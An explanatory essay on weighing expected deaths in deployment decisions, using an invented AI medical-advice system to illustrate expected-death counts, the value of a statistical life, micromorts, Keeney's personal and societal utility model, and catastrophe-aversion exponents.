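# Weighing expected deaths from AI systems in deployment decisions

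## What is being weighed when a technology may kill people?

Some technologies both save lives and take them. A drug may cure most patients and poison a few. A driverless car may prevent crashes caused by tired drivers but cause one that any driver would have avoided. Anyone deciding whether to adopt such a technology has to compare the deaths that would happen without it to the deaths it would cause, usually without knowing either number for certain. Decision analysis makes this comparison explicit, using probabilities and values that other people can read and dispute. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, date the name to 1963 and place much of the early work at Stanford University, where analysts applied the method to nuclear reactors, hurricanes and asbestos in factories.

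### Alternatives and the baseline

When deciding whether to deploy a technology, one option is nearly always to carry on as before. The baseline is what would happen in that case, including who would die, and a death toll means little without it. A hospital device that kills 50 patients a year is a large improvement if 400 a year would have died without it, but hard to justify if none would have.

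A decision should be judged by the odds the decision maker faced, because the decision maker doesn't control the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates this with a bridge that has to carry one very heavy load and has a 50% chance of collapsing unless it is reinforced. The people in charge skip the reinforcement, and the bridge holds. Few of us would say that they decided well, because the bridge held only by luck.

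Expected deaths are the simplest such standard. The number is the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability. A 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 30 deaths come to 3 expected deaths. Engineers often call this number "the risk", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces that usage to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. This is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, but it has had almost no effect on how everyone else uses the word.

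### An invented medical-advice system

In a fictional country, 1,000 people a year die of misdiagnosis, in separate cases, in different towns and from different mistakes. A company offers an AI system that gives medical advice. Each year it would prevent 500 of these deaths but cause 100 others, also in separate cases, among people who would have lived without it. Because every copy of the system runs the same software, there is also a 1% chance each year of a shared fault that kills 20,000 more people. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

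| | Chance in a given year | Deaths in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Without the system | certain | 1,000 |
| With the system, no shared fault | 99% | 600 |
| With the system, shared fault | 1% | 20,600 |

Expected deaths with the system are 0.99 × 600 + 0.01 × 20,600 = 800 a year, compared with 1,000 without it. By this count the country should adopt the system, which saves 200 lives a year on average. But no actual year would match that average, because the country would see 600 deaths in 99 years out of 100 and a catastrophe with 20,600 deaths in the remaining one.

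The comparison depends on the chance of the fault, q. Expected deaths with the system are 600 + 20,000 × q, which is lower than the baseline's 1,000 only if q is below 2%.

The verdict uncomfortably depends on q, the number the country knows least about. Hospitals can count misdiagnoses, and a trial can estimate how many the system prevents, but the chance of a fault that has never occurred comes from expert judgment. Decision theorists distinguish choices "under risk", where the chooser knows the probabilities, from choices "under uncertainty", where the chooser knows them only in part or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, outside of dice and coins, almost every real choice is made under uncertainty, and that treating the probabilities as known is a simplification. That simplification is fair for a component with a long and well-documented history of failures,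 but poor for a new type of component. Even ten years without the fault would barely help distinguish a yearly chance of 1% from one of 2%, because the system would have about a 90% chance of getting through those years without it in the first case and about an 82% chance in the second.

The baseline can also change. Suppose the country could spend the same money on second opinions and reduce misdiagnosis deaths to 700. The system, with 800 deaths, would then be the worse choice, even though it has not changed. Much of the disagreement over whether a technology "saves lives" arises because people are comparing it with different alternatives.

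### What people will pay to avoid a small risk

So far the comparison has not involved money, because there are deaths on both sides. But the system also costs money that could be spent on other things, so somebody has to weigh dollars against deaths.

The usual method begins by distinguishing identified lives from statistical ones. An identified life is that of a specific person, such as a patient on an operating table. Saving a statistical life means one fewer death, on average, in a large group whose members each face a slightly smaller risk. Nobody can say which of them would have died. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stresses that it estimates what people are willing to pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, and does not place a dollar value on individual lives.

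The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Suppose 100,000 people each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $130 to remove it. Dividing $130 by 1/100,000 gives $13 million, which is also the total the group would pay to prevent one expected death. Nobody in the group has offered to pay $13 million or agreed to die for that amount.

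Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2018), in *Mortality risk, insurance, and the value of life*, trace the framework to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 work. American agencies now use it routinely. An agency estimates how many statistical lives a rule would save and multiplies that number by the value of each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

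Economists estimate figures like the $130 by measuring how much more employers pay for slightly more dangerous work, or by asking people in surveys how much they value a small reduction in risk. Both kinds of evidence can be old. In *Revisiting EPA's VSL*, Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023) found that the EPA's estimate still rested on 17 wage studies and five surveys from 1974 to 1991. They think the newer literature is good enough to replace it.

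### The micromort

Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer and one of the founders of decision analysis, approached the same quantity from one person's point of view. In a 1980 essay, which Howard and Matheson reprint, he imagines a black pill that kills painlessly with a given probability and asks how much money you would want to swallow it. His example is a man of 25 who consumes $20,000 a year and has stated preferences about money, length of life and risk. This man would want $243 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. For small risks, the payment he wants rises in proportion to the chance of death, as if he valued his life at $2.43 million.

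Above a chance of death of about 1 in 100, the price rises faster than the risk. At 10.3% it becomes infinite, so no sum would get him to play Russian roulette, where the chance of death is 1 in 6.

Howard adds a white pill, which removes a risk the man already faces. For a small risk, he would pay about what he would have demanded to take the black pill. For a large risk, the two amounts differ greatly, because he cannot pay more than he has. Facing certain death, this man could raise $363,000 at most. So a person can consistently refuse every offer for his life and still have a limit on what he will spend to save it. The common objection that any finite figure must be absurd because nobody would sell his life for it is mistaken, since the figure is not the price of a whole life.

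Howard measured small risks in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The man in his example prices a micromort at $2.43, a price that holds for risks up to about 1,000 micromorts. In American accident statistics for 1966, the yearly risk was 270 micromorts from motor vehicles and 100 from falls. The man would therefore pay about $656 a year to eliminate his motor vehicle risk and $243 to eliminate his risk from falls. A device that prevented all car accidents would not be worth $1,000 a year to him.

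Micromorts can also express the medical-advice system's risk to a single user. Suppose, for this calculation only, that the system serves 10 million people who all face the same risk. Without it, each faces 100 micromorts a year from misdiagnosis. With it, each faces 80, of which 60 come from separate errors and 20 from the shared fault. All of these risks are well within the range where Howard's price holds. The shared fault's 1% chance of causing 20,000 deaths adds the same 20 micromorts to each user's risk as 200 unconnected deaths a year would, so a user's willingness to pay for their own safety doesn't distinguish between the two.

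### The official figures

The United States has no single official value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 20, 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has kept the same method since then, adjusting only for prices and real incomes. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services a central estimate of $14.1 million for changes in risk that occur in 2026, within a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. At the central estimate, avoiding one micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death) is worth $14.10.

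The value chosen from that range can decide a case. If the medical-advice system cost the country $3 billion a year more than the baseline, each of the 200 lives it saved would cost $15 million. Those lives are worth $2.82 billion at the central value, so the system would fail, but $4.3 billion at the high value, so it would pass. If the system costs no more than the baseline, the value of a statistical life doesn't affect the decision, and there is no need to argue about whether it should be $7 million or $21 million.

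The official number measures only an average person's willingness to trade money for small changes in the risk of death. It doesn't measure what a person is worth, what a company owes a grieving family, or what someone would pay to escape a large and certain danger. Willingness to pay depends on how much people have to spend. When Howard halves the consumption of the 25-year-old man in his example, the value he calculates for the man halves too, which is one reason agencies apply an average to everybody. The official number also doesn't vary with age, so the deaths of a child and a 90-year-old count the same. An agency that objects to this can value years of life instead. Kearsley divides $14.1 million by the remaining years of a 40-year-old, discounting later years at 3%, and gets $611,000 per year of life.

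People sometimes take the term "value of a statistical life" to mean the value of a named individual's life, as Resources' *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* notes. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life*, by an economist, proposes replacing the term with "willingness to swap" other goods for a tiny reduction in the chance of sudden death, which is more accurate but has not caught on.

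Politics can also change the value an agency puts on a life. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on February 24, citing weak methods and the appearance of inflated benefits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CPSC Reverses Methodology to Measure Benefits of Safety Regulations* says the Commission objected that the guidance counted children's lives double. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) says the EPA has stopped counting the benefits of lives saved when it evaluates air-pollution rules. If so, the EPA now in effect values each life saved by those rules at zero, where earlier it used about $11.7 million.

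### Should anyone set such a price for other people?

Howard meant the method for people deciding about their own lives, or for agents they had chosen. He started from the principle that nobody may impose a large risk on another person without that person's consent. In the discussion printed with the essay, a questioner asked how to add up the values of a group for public policy, and Howard answered that this was "precisely what I would not do". He argued that once officials may decide what other people's lives are worth, they can set the value as low as they like. A. S. Curran, a county health commissioner in the audience, replied that officials have no choice, because somebody has to decide how much of the taxpayers' money to spend on getting a solvent out of their wells.

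Curran's position is stronger in practice, because a decision implies a price even when officials refuse to name one. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of earthquake-proofing schools. Many officials will not openly trade money against children's lives, and when they avoid the trade-off they tend to undervalue the children. A paper on nuclear design by Howard, Daniel Owen and James Matheson raises the problem of inconsistent spending. If one safety programme spends $20 million to prevent a death and another could prevent one for $1 million but lacks the funds, moving $20 million from the first to the second would lose one life and save twenty. A single explicit value would expose the waste. But a better price does not answer Howard's worry, which is about who may impose the risk.

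### Utility and gambles

Counting expected deaths takes for granted that 20,000 deaths are exactly 20,000 times as bad as one. A chooser may disagree, and utility theory gives a way to write the disagreement down. A utility function is a numerical scale for outcomes on which a consistent chooser prefers the option with the highest average. The average, or expected utility, is the sum over all outcomes of probability times utility:

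EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

Risk aversion is familiar from decisions about money. Suppose you have a ticket with an even chance of paying €100 or nothing, and the least you would sell it for is €30. On your scale of value, €30 is halfway between nothing and €100. You are risk averse because you would accept €30 for a ticket worth €50 on average.

The same questions work for deaths. We can give 0 deaths a utility of 1 and 200 deaths a utility of 0, then ask the chooser to compare 100 certain deaths with a gamble that ends in either 0 or 200. We adjust the odds until the two seem equally bad to the chooser, and the chance of 0 deaths at that point is the utility of 100 deaths. Someone who settles on 50% is risk neutral and compares the options only by expected deaths. Someone who will not gamble unless the chance of 0 deaths is at least 70% is risk averse and prefers 100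 certain deaths to an even bet. Someone who would accept 40% is risk prone and would take the even bet for the chance that nobody dies.

None of the three is making a mistake in arithmetic, and it is not obvious which attitude is the decent one. A utility function represents one such attitude, which the chooser must then apply consistently. It can also include more than the number of deaths, for instance by scoring the loss to victims and their families separately from the disruption to society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls maximising expected utility the prevailing theory and lists four challenges to it: infinite values, goods that people cannot rank against each other, vague probabilities, and forms of caution that the theory does not allow.

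### What the count leaves out

A count of expected deaths does not reflect how the deaths are grouped. A 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies has an expected toll of 0.001, and a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty die has an expected toll of 0.0005, so the second is better by this measure. Plenty of people would still choose the first to be sure of avoiding the disaster, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that as a morally reasonable position. The medical-advice system raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a quarter of its expected deaths, 200 out of 800, would come all at once or not at all. Counting those 200 like any other deaths assumes, without argument, that a large accident deserves no extra weight.

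Who bears the risk also matters. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The first has the lower expected toll, 0.9 against 1, but most of us would still hesitate to impose a 90% risk on anyone. The medical system's total is 800 regardless of who is rescued and who is killed, but the 500 people it rescues might live far from any doctor, while the 100 it kills might have had good doctors all along and no say in the change.

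Another consideration is who causes the deaths. Throwing a brick at a man from a high building differs from tossing it off without looking, and both differ from failing to catch a falling brick, even if the chance of a death is the same. Of the 800 expected deaths with the medical system, 500 would result from misdiagnoses it failed to prevent, and the other 300 would be people who would have lived without it.

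## How does a utility model separate personal harm from harm to society?

Deaths harm both the victims' families and the rest of society, and a plain count of deaths does not separate these harms. When 200 people die in one air crash, 200 families lose someone, and the rest of the country suffers too because travellers cancel flights and politicians spend months on inquiries and new rules. If the same people died in 200 separate car crashes, their families would lose just as much, but the rest of the country would hardly notice.

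Ralph Keeney (1980), in *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities*, distinguished the personal impact of deaths from their societal impact. Personal impact is the suffering and loss of the victims, their families and their friends. Societal impact includes the public distress and the political, social and economic disruption that follow. Keeney built a preference model for each, combined the two into an overall score, and described how an analyst can get the necessary judgments from a decision maker.

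The paper's abstract lists these steps without equations. The equations below are reconstructed from rules Keeney set out four years earlier, and the interview after them is invented.

### Why two scales?

*Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) divides the analysis of a decision into two parts. An impact model estimates the possible results of each option and how likely each is. For the medical-advice system, this is the table of death tolls and their probabilities, 99% and 1%. A preference model then scores how bad each result would be. Keeney complained that most environmental studies stopped after the first part and left officials to weigh the results in their heads. He argued that if a problem is so complicated that predicting the results takes a model, a model can help evaluate them too.

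Separating personal harm from societal harm makes the evaluation easier because the decision maker can consider them one at a time. It also allows the two to grow at different rates as the number of deaths increases. The personal harm of 20,000 deaths is plausibly about 20,000 times that of one death, since each family's loss is much the same whatever happens to other families. That reasoning doesn't apply to societal harm, because 20,000 deaths from a software fault that gives bad medical advice could bring down a government, whereas a single death from the same fault might only be reported in the local paper.

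### Joining the two scores

Let P be the utility for personal impact and S the utility for societal impact. Each runs from 1, for no harm, down to 0, for the worst harm under consideration. Suppose the chooser's preferences among gambles on each kind of harm do not depend on the level of the other kind, which is the condition called utility independence. Keeney had proved that the overall score U must then take one of two forms, and a single equation covers both:

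U = a × P + b × S + c × P × S

The weights a and b lie between 0 and 1, and c equals 1 − a − b, so that U is 1 when there is no harm of either kind. If a and b add up to 1, c is zero and U is the weighted sum of the two scores, which requires a stronger assumption than utility independence.

Now take 25,000 deaths in a year as the worst case for the fictional country, and let the personal score fall in a straight line:

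P = 1 − x / 25,000

Here x is the number of deaths. On a straight line, each death lowers the score by 1/25,000, whether it is the first of the year or the twenty-thousandth. If later deaths counted for less, the last victim's family would matter less than the first victim's merely because other people had also died. That is hard to defend on a scale meant to cover only what happens to victims and those close to them. There is a small exception when a whole household dies together, since fewer relatives are left to grieve.

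Suppose the societal score S falls in the same straight line as the personal score P, and the model adds the two. The baseline of 1,000 deaths then scores 0.960. With the system, a year without the shared fault (600 deaths) scores 0.976 and a year with it (20,600 deaths) scores 0.176, so the average is 0.99 × 0.976 + 0.01 × 0.176 = 0.968. The scores 0.960 and 0.968 are the earlier figures of 1,000 and 800 expected deaths in different units. The weights make no difference, because P and S are equal at every death toll. Separating the two harms can matter only if at least one score does not fall in a straight line or the scores combine in some way other than addition.

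### An interview with a health minister

An analyst has to interview someone to find out whether a utility scale is curved. *Evaluating Technological Risk* (Lathrop, 1981), a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, describes how such interviews work. The analyst first tests which assumptions the person accepts, to find the simplest equation that fits them, and then asks for the judgments that set the equation's numbers. The method assumes that people choose badly between complicated options but can choose between simple ones in line with what they really want, so the analyst uses the equation to extend the simple choices to the complicated one.

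Suppose the analyst interviews the country's health minister. To discuss disruption separately from deaths, the analyst labels each level of disruption by the death toll that would usually cause it. A "5,000-death disruption" is the distress and upheaval that normally follow 5,000 deaths. The minister can then imagine either harm without the other. A false alarm might cause a huge disruption and kill nobody, or the public might not notice thousands of deaths because nobody connects them.

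To test independence, the analyst asks the minister to choose between 12,500 certain deaths and an even chance of 0 or 25,000, with the public calm either way. He then repeats the question with the country already in the worst disruption, and her answer stays the same. Next he offers her gambles on disruption with the number of deaths fixed, and her answer doesn't change when he changes that number. The equation above therefore applies to her.

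When she considers only personal harm, the decision-maker is indifferent between 10,000 certain deaths and an even chance of 0 or 20,000, and between 2,000 certain deaths and an even chance of 0 or 4,000. Her reason is that each family's loss is the same however many other people die. The analyst therefore draws the curve for personal harm as a straight line.

**The societal curve.** Now nobody dies and only the disruption varies. The minister can have a 12,500-death disruption for certain, or a gamble between no disruption and a 25,000-death disruption. The analyst changes the odds until she cannot choose, which happens when the chance of no disruption is 75%. The 12,500-death disruption therefore scores 0.75, where a straight line would have put it at 0.5. She will accept a moderate upheaval to avoid a large chance of the worst one. Similar questions give 0.96 for a 5,000-death disruption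 and 0.36 for a 20,000-death disruption. All three answers fit this curve:

S = 1 − (x / 25,000)²

Real answers would be messier, and the analyst would have to go back over the ones that conflicted.

The analyst finds the weights by asking the minister to compare two certain outcomes with a gamble that ends either in no harm or in 25,000 deaths together with the worst disruption. The first certain outcome is the worst disruption with no deaths. She is indifferent between it and the gamble when the chance of no harm is 70%. P is 1 and S is 0 in this outcome, so its overall score is a, which must be 0.7. The second certain outcome is 25,000 deaths with no disruption. She is indifferent between it and the gamble when the chance of no harm is 30%, so b is 0.3. Because a and b add up to 1, c is 0 and the weighted scores can simply be added. If she had answered 60% and 30%, c would have been 0.1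 and the equation would have kept its third term.

A weight of 0.3 on societal harm compares the whole drop from no harm to the worst harm on each scale, so it would have to change if the analyst chose a different worst case. It does not mean that society matters 30% and families 70%. The weights are easier to understand as a trade-off, in which the worst disruption is as bad as the personal harm of about 10,700 deaths (0.3 ÷ 0.7 × 25,000). The analyst should tell the minister this straight away. If she is appalled at the idea of letting 10,700 people die to prevent that disruption, her weight on societal harm is too high and they should go back to the questions.

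People have completed much longer interviews than this one. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, assessed utility functions with ten attributes for members of Woodward-Clyde, covering their personal, professional and financial goals. But those members were describing what they wanted for themselves and their company, while the health minister has to answer for millions of people who take no part in the interview.

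### Different answers, different verdicts

With the health minister's curves and weights, the medical-advice system still scores higher, at 0.9754 to 0.9715. That gap is equivalent to saving about 138 lives a year, because the system saves 200 on average and she counts the extra risk of upheaval as equivalent to about 62 deaths. With her answers, the highest yearly chance of a shared fault that she should accept also falls from 2% to about 1.5%.

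Her colleagues might answer differently. Suppose the finance minister gives the same curves but weights societal harm at 0.6 and personal harm at 0.4. The interior minister uses those weights but thinks the first few hundred deaths do much of the damage to public confidence and each later death adds less, so his societal score is 1 − √(x / 25,000).

| Who answers | Societal scale | Weight on societal harm | Score without the system | Score with the system | Choice |
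|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with two straight scales | straight | any | 0.9600 | 0.9680 | adopt |
| Health minister | harm speeds up | 0.3 | 0.9715 | 0.9754 | adopt |
| Finance minister | harm speeds up | 0.6 | 0.9830 | 0.9828 | do not adopt |
| Interior minister | harm levels off | 0.6 | 0.8640 | 0.8897 | adopt |

Scores in different rows cannot be compared, because each row uses its own scale. Within a row, the higher score wins.

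Only the finance minister rejects the system, and his position is more extreme than the weight of 0.6 makes it look. The system saves 200 lives and raises expected societal harm by 0.00576 of the worst disruption. To reject it on this curve, he has to consider the worst disruption worse than the personal harm of about 34,700 deaths (200 ÷ 0.00576), which is more deaths than the scale covers. He might be able to defend that if he expects trust in medicine to collapse and people to die for years as a result, but then he should add those deaths to the forecast instead of hiding them in the weight.

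The interior minister's case shows that the shape of the curve can matter more than the weight. If societal harm levels off as deaths rise, the system does better on both scales and is the better choice whatever the weights. Lathrop reports that Keeney guessed that each further death adds less societal harm than the one before, a view that many people who fear disasters would reject.

All of these scores depend on the total number of deaths in a year, so a year with 600 unconnected fatal misdiagnoses scores the same as a year in which 600 patients die in one hospital fire. Lathrop points out that a utility function over the number of deaths can reflect whether deaths occur together in the same possible outcome, but not whether they occur in the same town or week. An analyst who thinks place or timing matters has to add a separate measure and ask more questions.

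### The cost in expected deaths

The finance minister's choice leads to 200 more expected deaths a year. Anyone whose overall score is not a straight line will, in some cases, prefer an option with more expected deaths. If the score bends, there must be some certain death toll and some gamble with the same expected deaths where the chooser prefers one to the other. They would still prefer that option if it had very slightly more expected deaths. The overall score always agrees with minimising expected deaths only if it is straight, so the personal and societal scores can both bend only if the bends cancel out.

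Lathrop called this a troubling dilemma. Officials who consider anything beyond expected deaths can be accused of using a method that kills people, at least on average. He added that the extra deaths are not a loss by the score's own standard, since the chooser has decided that avoiding something else is worth them. This defence is reasonable, but only as good as the judgments behind the score. A minister who accepts 200 more expected deaths a year for the sake of public calm should be able to tell that to the people most likely to die.

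### Does the method answer anything?

Lathrop objected that utility analysis supplies an equation with gaps and a list of questions for filling them, but not the utility function itself. He said the method "only rephrases the questions into simpler, more understandable forms", and he thought these were just as hard to answer. The minister, who began the interview unsure whether to accept a small chance of 20,000 deaths, has had to decide by the end how many quiet deaths are as bad as a national panic.

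The questions also involve choices unlike any in people's normal experience because, as Lathrop observed, analysts design the model first and then ask whatever it requires. For example, no minister has had to deal with 25,000 deaths that left the public calm. Lathrop wanted analysts to start with the concerns that drive political decisions and build the model around them.

The analyst's choice of model can also affect the result. Lathrop describes another model from 1980, in which Sam Bodily combined what individuals would pay to reduce their own risk with a utility measure of attitudes to group risk. The model included factors such as how many people share a risk and how voluntary it is. Across a set of examples, these factors changed the effective value of a life by 170%.

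Keeney had already conceded that utility theory is "not a panacea", but he defended it as a way to address difficulties that officials otherwise avoid. The interview supports his defence. The health minister may never have considered how many deaths she would accept to prevent a panic, but her decision about the system implies an answer. Once she sees the figure of 10,700, she can reject it and change her weights. Restating a hard question is useful if it exposes a mistake, but Lathrop is right that restating it cannot show her whether the correct figure is 10,700, 1,000 or zero.

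Lathrop did not want to abandon the method either. His own proposal for a better model also used utility theory, and *Decision Analysis for the Evaluation of Risk in Nuclear Waste Management* (Lathrop and Watson, 1981) took a decision-analytic approach to regulating nuclear waste, based on numerical indices of radiological risk.

### Whose values?

The three ministers disagree, and the equation provides no way to choose which of them to ask. Lathrop thought this was a bigger problem than the difficulty of the questions, because people usually disagree about such trade-offs enough that the choice of person matters. An analyst who interviews several people has to combine their answers, and economists have not agreed on a way to do that. Lathrop also doubted whether a model should settle who ought to bear a risk. He thought that might be a matter for political bargaining, which an analysis could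 help one or more sides conduct but should not replace.

Keeney suggested assessing a separate utility function for each group. If one official makes the final decision, she can weigh the groups' utilities against each other and decide openly how much one group should lose for another's benefit. If the groups have to decide together, they can compare their functions to see where they agree, and may also find an option they all prefer. If they don't, they can use the comparison as a starting point for a compromise.

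One example is a doctoral dissertation by Gros on where to put nuclear power stations on the New England coast. Gros assessed utility functions for environmentalists, utility companies, regulatory agencies and local groups. Each function covered four measures: cost, the population within fifteen miles, the temperature of the cooling water when discharged, and the number of 1,000-megawatt units on the site. However, the answers came from individuals who knew each group's interests. Asking an expert on local opinion is easier than asking the locals, but the locals might not recognise the values assigned to them.

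The same approach would help the medical-advice country more than averaging its ministers' views would. Three of the four rows in the table favour the system, so the remaining dispute is whether societal harm grows faster as deaths increase and whether the worst disruption is worse than 34,700 deaths. The ministers can debate those two questions without reopening everything else. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, a later paper on how fairly public risks are spread, uses a utility model in this way to investigate what different value judgments imply for the options.

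Keeney (1984), in *Ethics, Decision Analysis, and Public Risk*, defended the method more broadly. He examined where ethical assumptions enter an analysis, including how merely doing one may introduce them, and concluded that the method is flexible enough to accommodate many ethical viewpoints. This answers the objection that decision analysis forces a single morality on its users, but it doesn't answer Lathrop. In a way it supports his point, because a method that can accommodate the values of all three ministers gives no reason to prefer one minister's values to another's. Somebody still needs the authority to choose, and Howard's objection to officials setting the value of other people's lives applies to these weights as well.

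### Who compares the options?

Lathrop suspected that the biggest obstacle might lie outside the model. Utility analysis assumes that someone compares the risks and benefits of all the options, and he doubted that anyone did this in the regulation of American nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced what looked like yes-or-no decisions on single proposals, while the real choice between power sources resulted from the uncoordinated actions of several agencies and private companies.

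His example of analysis failing to influence politics was a proposed import terminal for liquefied natural gas at Oxnard, California. A consulting firm found the site very safe, but its report also described a worst credible accident in which an extremely unlikely chain of events could kill up to 70,000 people. The number of possible deaths influenced the political process more than the low probability did, and the terminal was eventually required to be far from any city. The applicant had based its plans on the technical analysis and had to change them. A utility model might have had no more influence than the consultants' report, because it also multiplies the harm of the worst accident by its probability.

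The same thing could easily happen with the medical-advice system. The company would apply to a regulator, which would judge whether the system was safe enough to approve. Spending the money on second opinions instead would cut misdiagnosis deaths to 700, but that option would belong to a different budget and perhaps a different ministry. The regulator could elicit every curve and weight carefully, find that 800 expected deaths are better than 1,000, and approve the system without anyone considering the option with 700. Lathrop thought that getting institutions to compare their real alternatives might do more good than any improvement to the models.

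## Is one disaster worse than the same number of separate deaths?

The ministers' curves scored only the year's total, so one large accident counted the same as many separate deaths. Many people think the large accident is worse. From the 1970s, analysts of nuclear power and other large hazards looked for a simple way to put that opinion into a calculation. Most of their proposals raised an accident's death toll to a power:

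harm = N^α

Here N is the number of people the accident kills, and the analyst chooses the exponent α (alpha). With α = 1, an accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 100 accidents that kill one person each. With α = 2, it is as bad as 10,000 single-death accidents, and with α = 0.8, it is as bad as about 40. An exponent above 1 therefore expresses catastrophe aversion, and one below 1 expresses a risk-prone attitude.

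It isn't obvious which attitude is right. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, recall an example from Thomas Schelling. A family of four has to fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but they don't know which. If a defective aircraft always crashes and kills everyone aboard, taking one aircraft each guarantees that exactly one of them dies. Flying together gives a 1/4 chance that all four die and a 3/4 chance that nobody does. Both options have 1 expected death. With α = 2, flying together scores 1/4 × 4² = 4 and flying separately scores 1, so flying separately is better under the formula. Schelling thought they should fly together, because then there would be almost no chance of some of them surviving to mourn the others.

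The US President and Vice President, on the other hand, do not travel together, so that the country does not lose both at once. The family cares about the effect on its own members, and the government cares about the effect on society, so a single exponent would be wrong for one of them.

### Where the exponents came from

*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) reviewed the exponents that analysts had proposed applying to the number of deaths in an accident. Richard Wilson suggested 2 in 1975, to reflect the common view that the public minds one large accident more than many small ones. Joseph Ferreira and Louis Slesin suggested 3, and Griesmeyer and Okrent proposed 1.2 for nuclear reactor decision rules.

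Ferreira and Slesin based their exponent on records of how often accidents of different sizes happen. Suppose accidents that kill ten times as many people are a thousand times rarer. Frequency multiplied by N³, where N is the number of deaths, is then the same for accidents of every size. If society has reduced the frequency of each size of accident until all sizes are equally tolerable, the exponent of 3 describes how heavily society weighs larger accidents. Rheinberger and Treich trace this method of inferring attitudes from accident records to a 1969 paper by Chauncey Starr. The inference is weak, since large accidents may be rare simply because more things have to go wrong at once. Meteorites that destroy cities are rarer than meteorites that break windows for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences.

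The case for an exponent of exactly 1 is that every death should count the same. Lichtenstein and colleagues argued that officials have a moral duty to save as many lives as possible, which makes them risk neutral. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, quotes that argument but doubts that it settles the matter. She points out that almost any public spending could have gone towards extending someone's life, and that nobody wants to cancel every programme that doesn't extend lives. This is a fair reply to the view that saving lives must always come first, but it doesn't explain why 100 deaths in one accident should matter more than 100 deaths in separate accidents.

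Keeney argued instead for a risk-prone curve, partly because he guessed that societal impact levels off as deaths rise. His other reason was fairness. His paper *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) proved that anyone who wants to spread risks evenly across people must be risk prone about the number of deaths.

### What the exponent does to the medical-advice system

The fictional country's 1,000 baseline deaths are separate, so each scores 1 and the total is 1,000 for any exponent α. If the shared fault counts as one accident, the medical-advice system's score is 600 + 0.01 × 20,000^α.

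| α | Proposed by | Separate deaths as bad as one 20,000-death accident | Score with the system | Highest acceptable yearly chance of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | an example of a risk-prone value | 2,760 | 628 | 14.5% |
| 1 | risk-neutral analysts | 20,000 | 800 | 2% |
| 1.2 | Griesmeyer and Okrent | 145,000 | 2,050 | 0.28% |
| 2 | Wilson | 400 million | 4 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 | Ferreira and Slesin | 8 trillion | 80 billion | 1 in 20 billion |

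The lower score is better, so the country should adopt the system in the first two rows and reject it in the other three. The decision changes when 0.01 × 20,000^α equals 400, the number of separate deaths the system avoids each year. This α is about 1.07, only slightly above 1, so an official who gives large accidents even a little extra weight will reject a system that saves 200 lives a year on average.

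The higher exponents have consequences that their supporters would probably not accept. With Wilson's exponent of 2, an accident that kills 20,000 people is as bad as 400 million separate deaths, which is more than the population of any country except India and China. With an exponent of 3, it is as bad as 8 trillion separate deaths, or about a thousand times the number of people alive. The formula applies the same exponent to accidents of every size, so an exponent that might look reasonable for a train crash gives these results for larger accidents.

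The formula also requires someone to decide what counts as one accident. A shared software fault might kill 20,000 people over several months, in hundreds of hospitals. Rheinberger and Treich note that deaths can be bunched by cause, by group, by time or by place, and these groupings can differ. With the exponent of 1.2, if officials treat the fault as one accident, the system scores 2,050 and they reject it. If they treat the same deaths as 2,000 local incidents with 10 deaths each, the system scores 917 and they adopt it.

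### What people choose when asked

If α is supposed to describe what the public wants, researchers can ask the public. Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students to imagine they were regulators choosing between two safety rules. One would reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person each, and the other would reduce the frequency of accidents that kill hundreds. More than 70% chose the first.

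Rheinberger and Treich count this result as evidence for a risk-prone attitude. It is also evidence against strong catastrophe aversion, because a student with an exponent of 2 or 3 would have prioritized the large accidents.

An earlier experiment suggested the opposite. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with a gamble in which everyone in the group faces a small, independent risk of dying. In a group of 100, each person's risk would be 1 in 100, so both options have one expected death. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 participants preferred the certain death.

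"Catastrophe" overstates what those participants were avoiding. The gamble has about a 37% chance of no deaths, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. The chance of six or more is only about 1 in 1,900. A person who rejects it may be worried about two or three deaths, or may simply prefer to know what will happen.

The result also did not replicate. In *Equity in Social Risk*, Keller and Sarin (1988) gave 53 people the choice, and 42 took the gamble.

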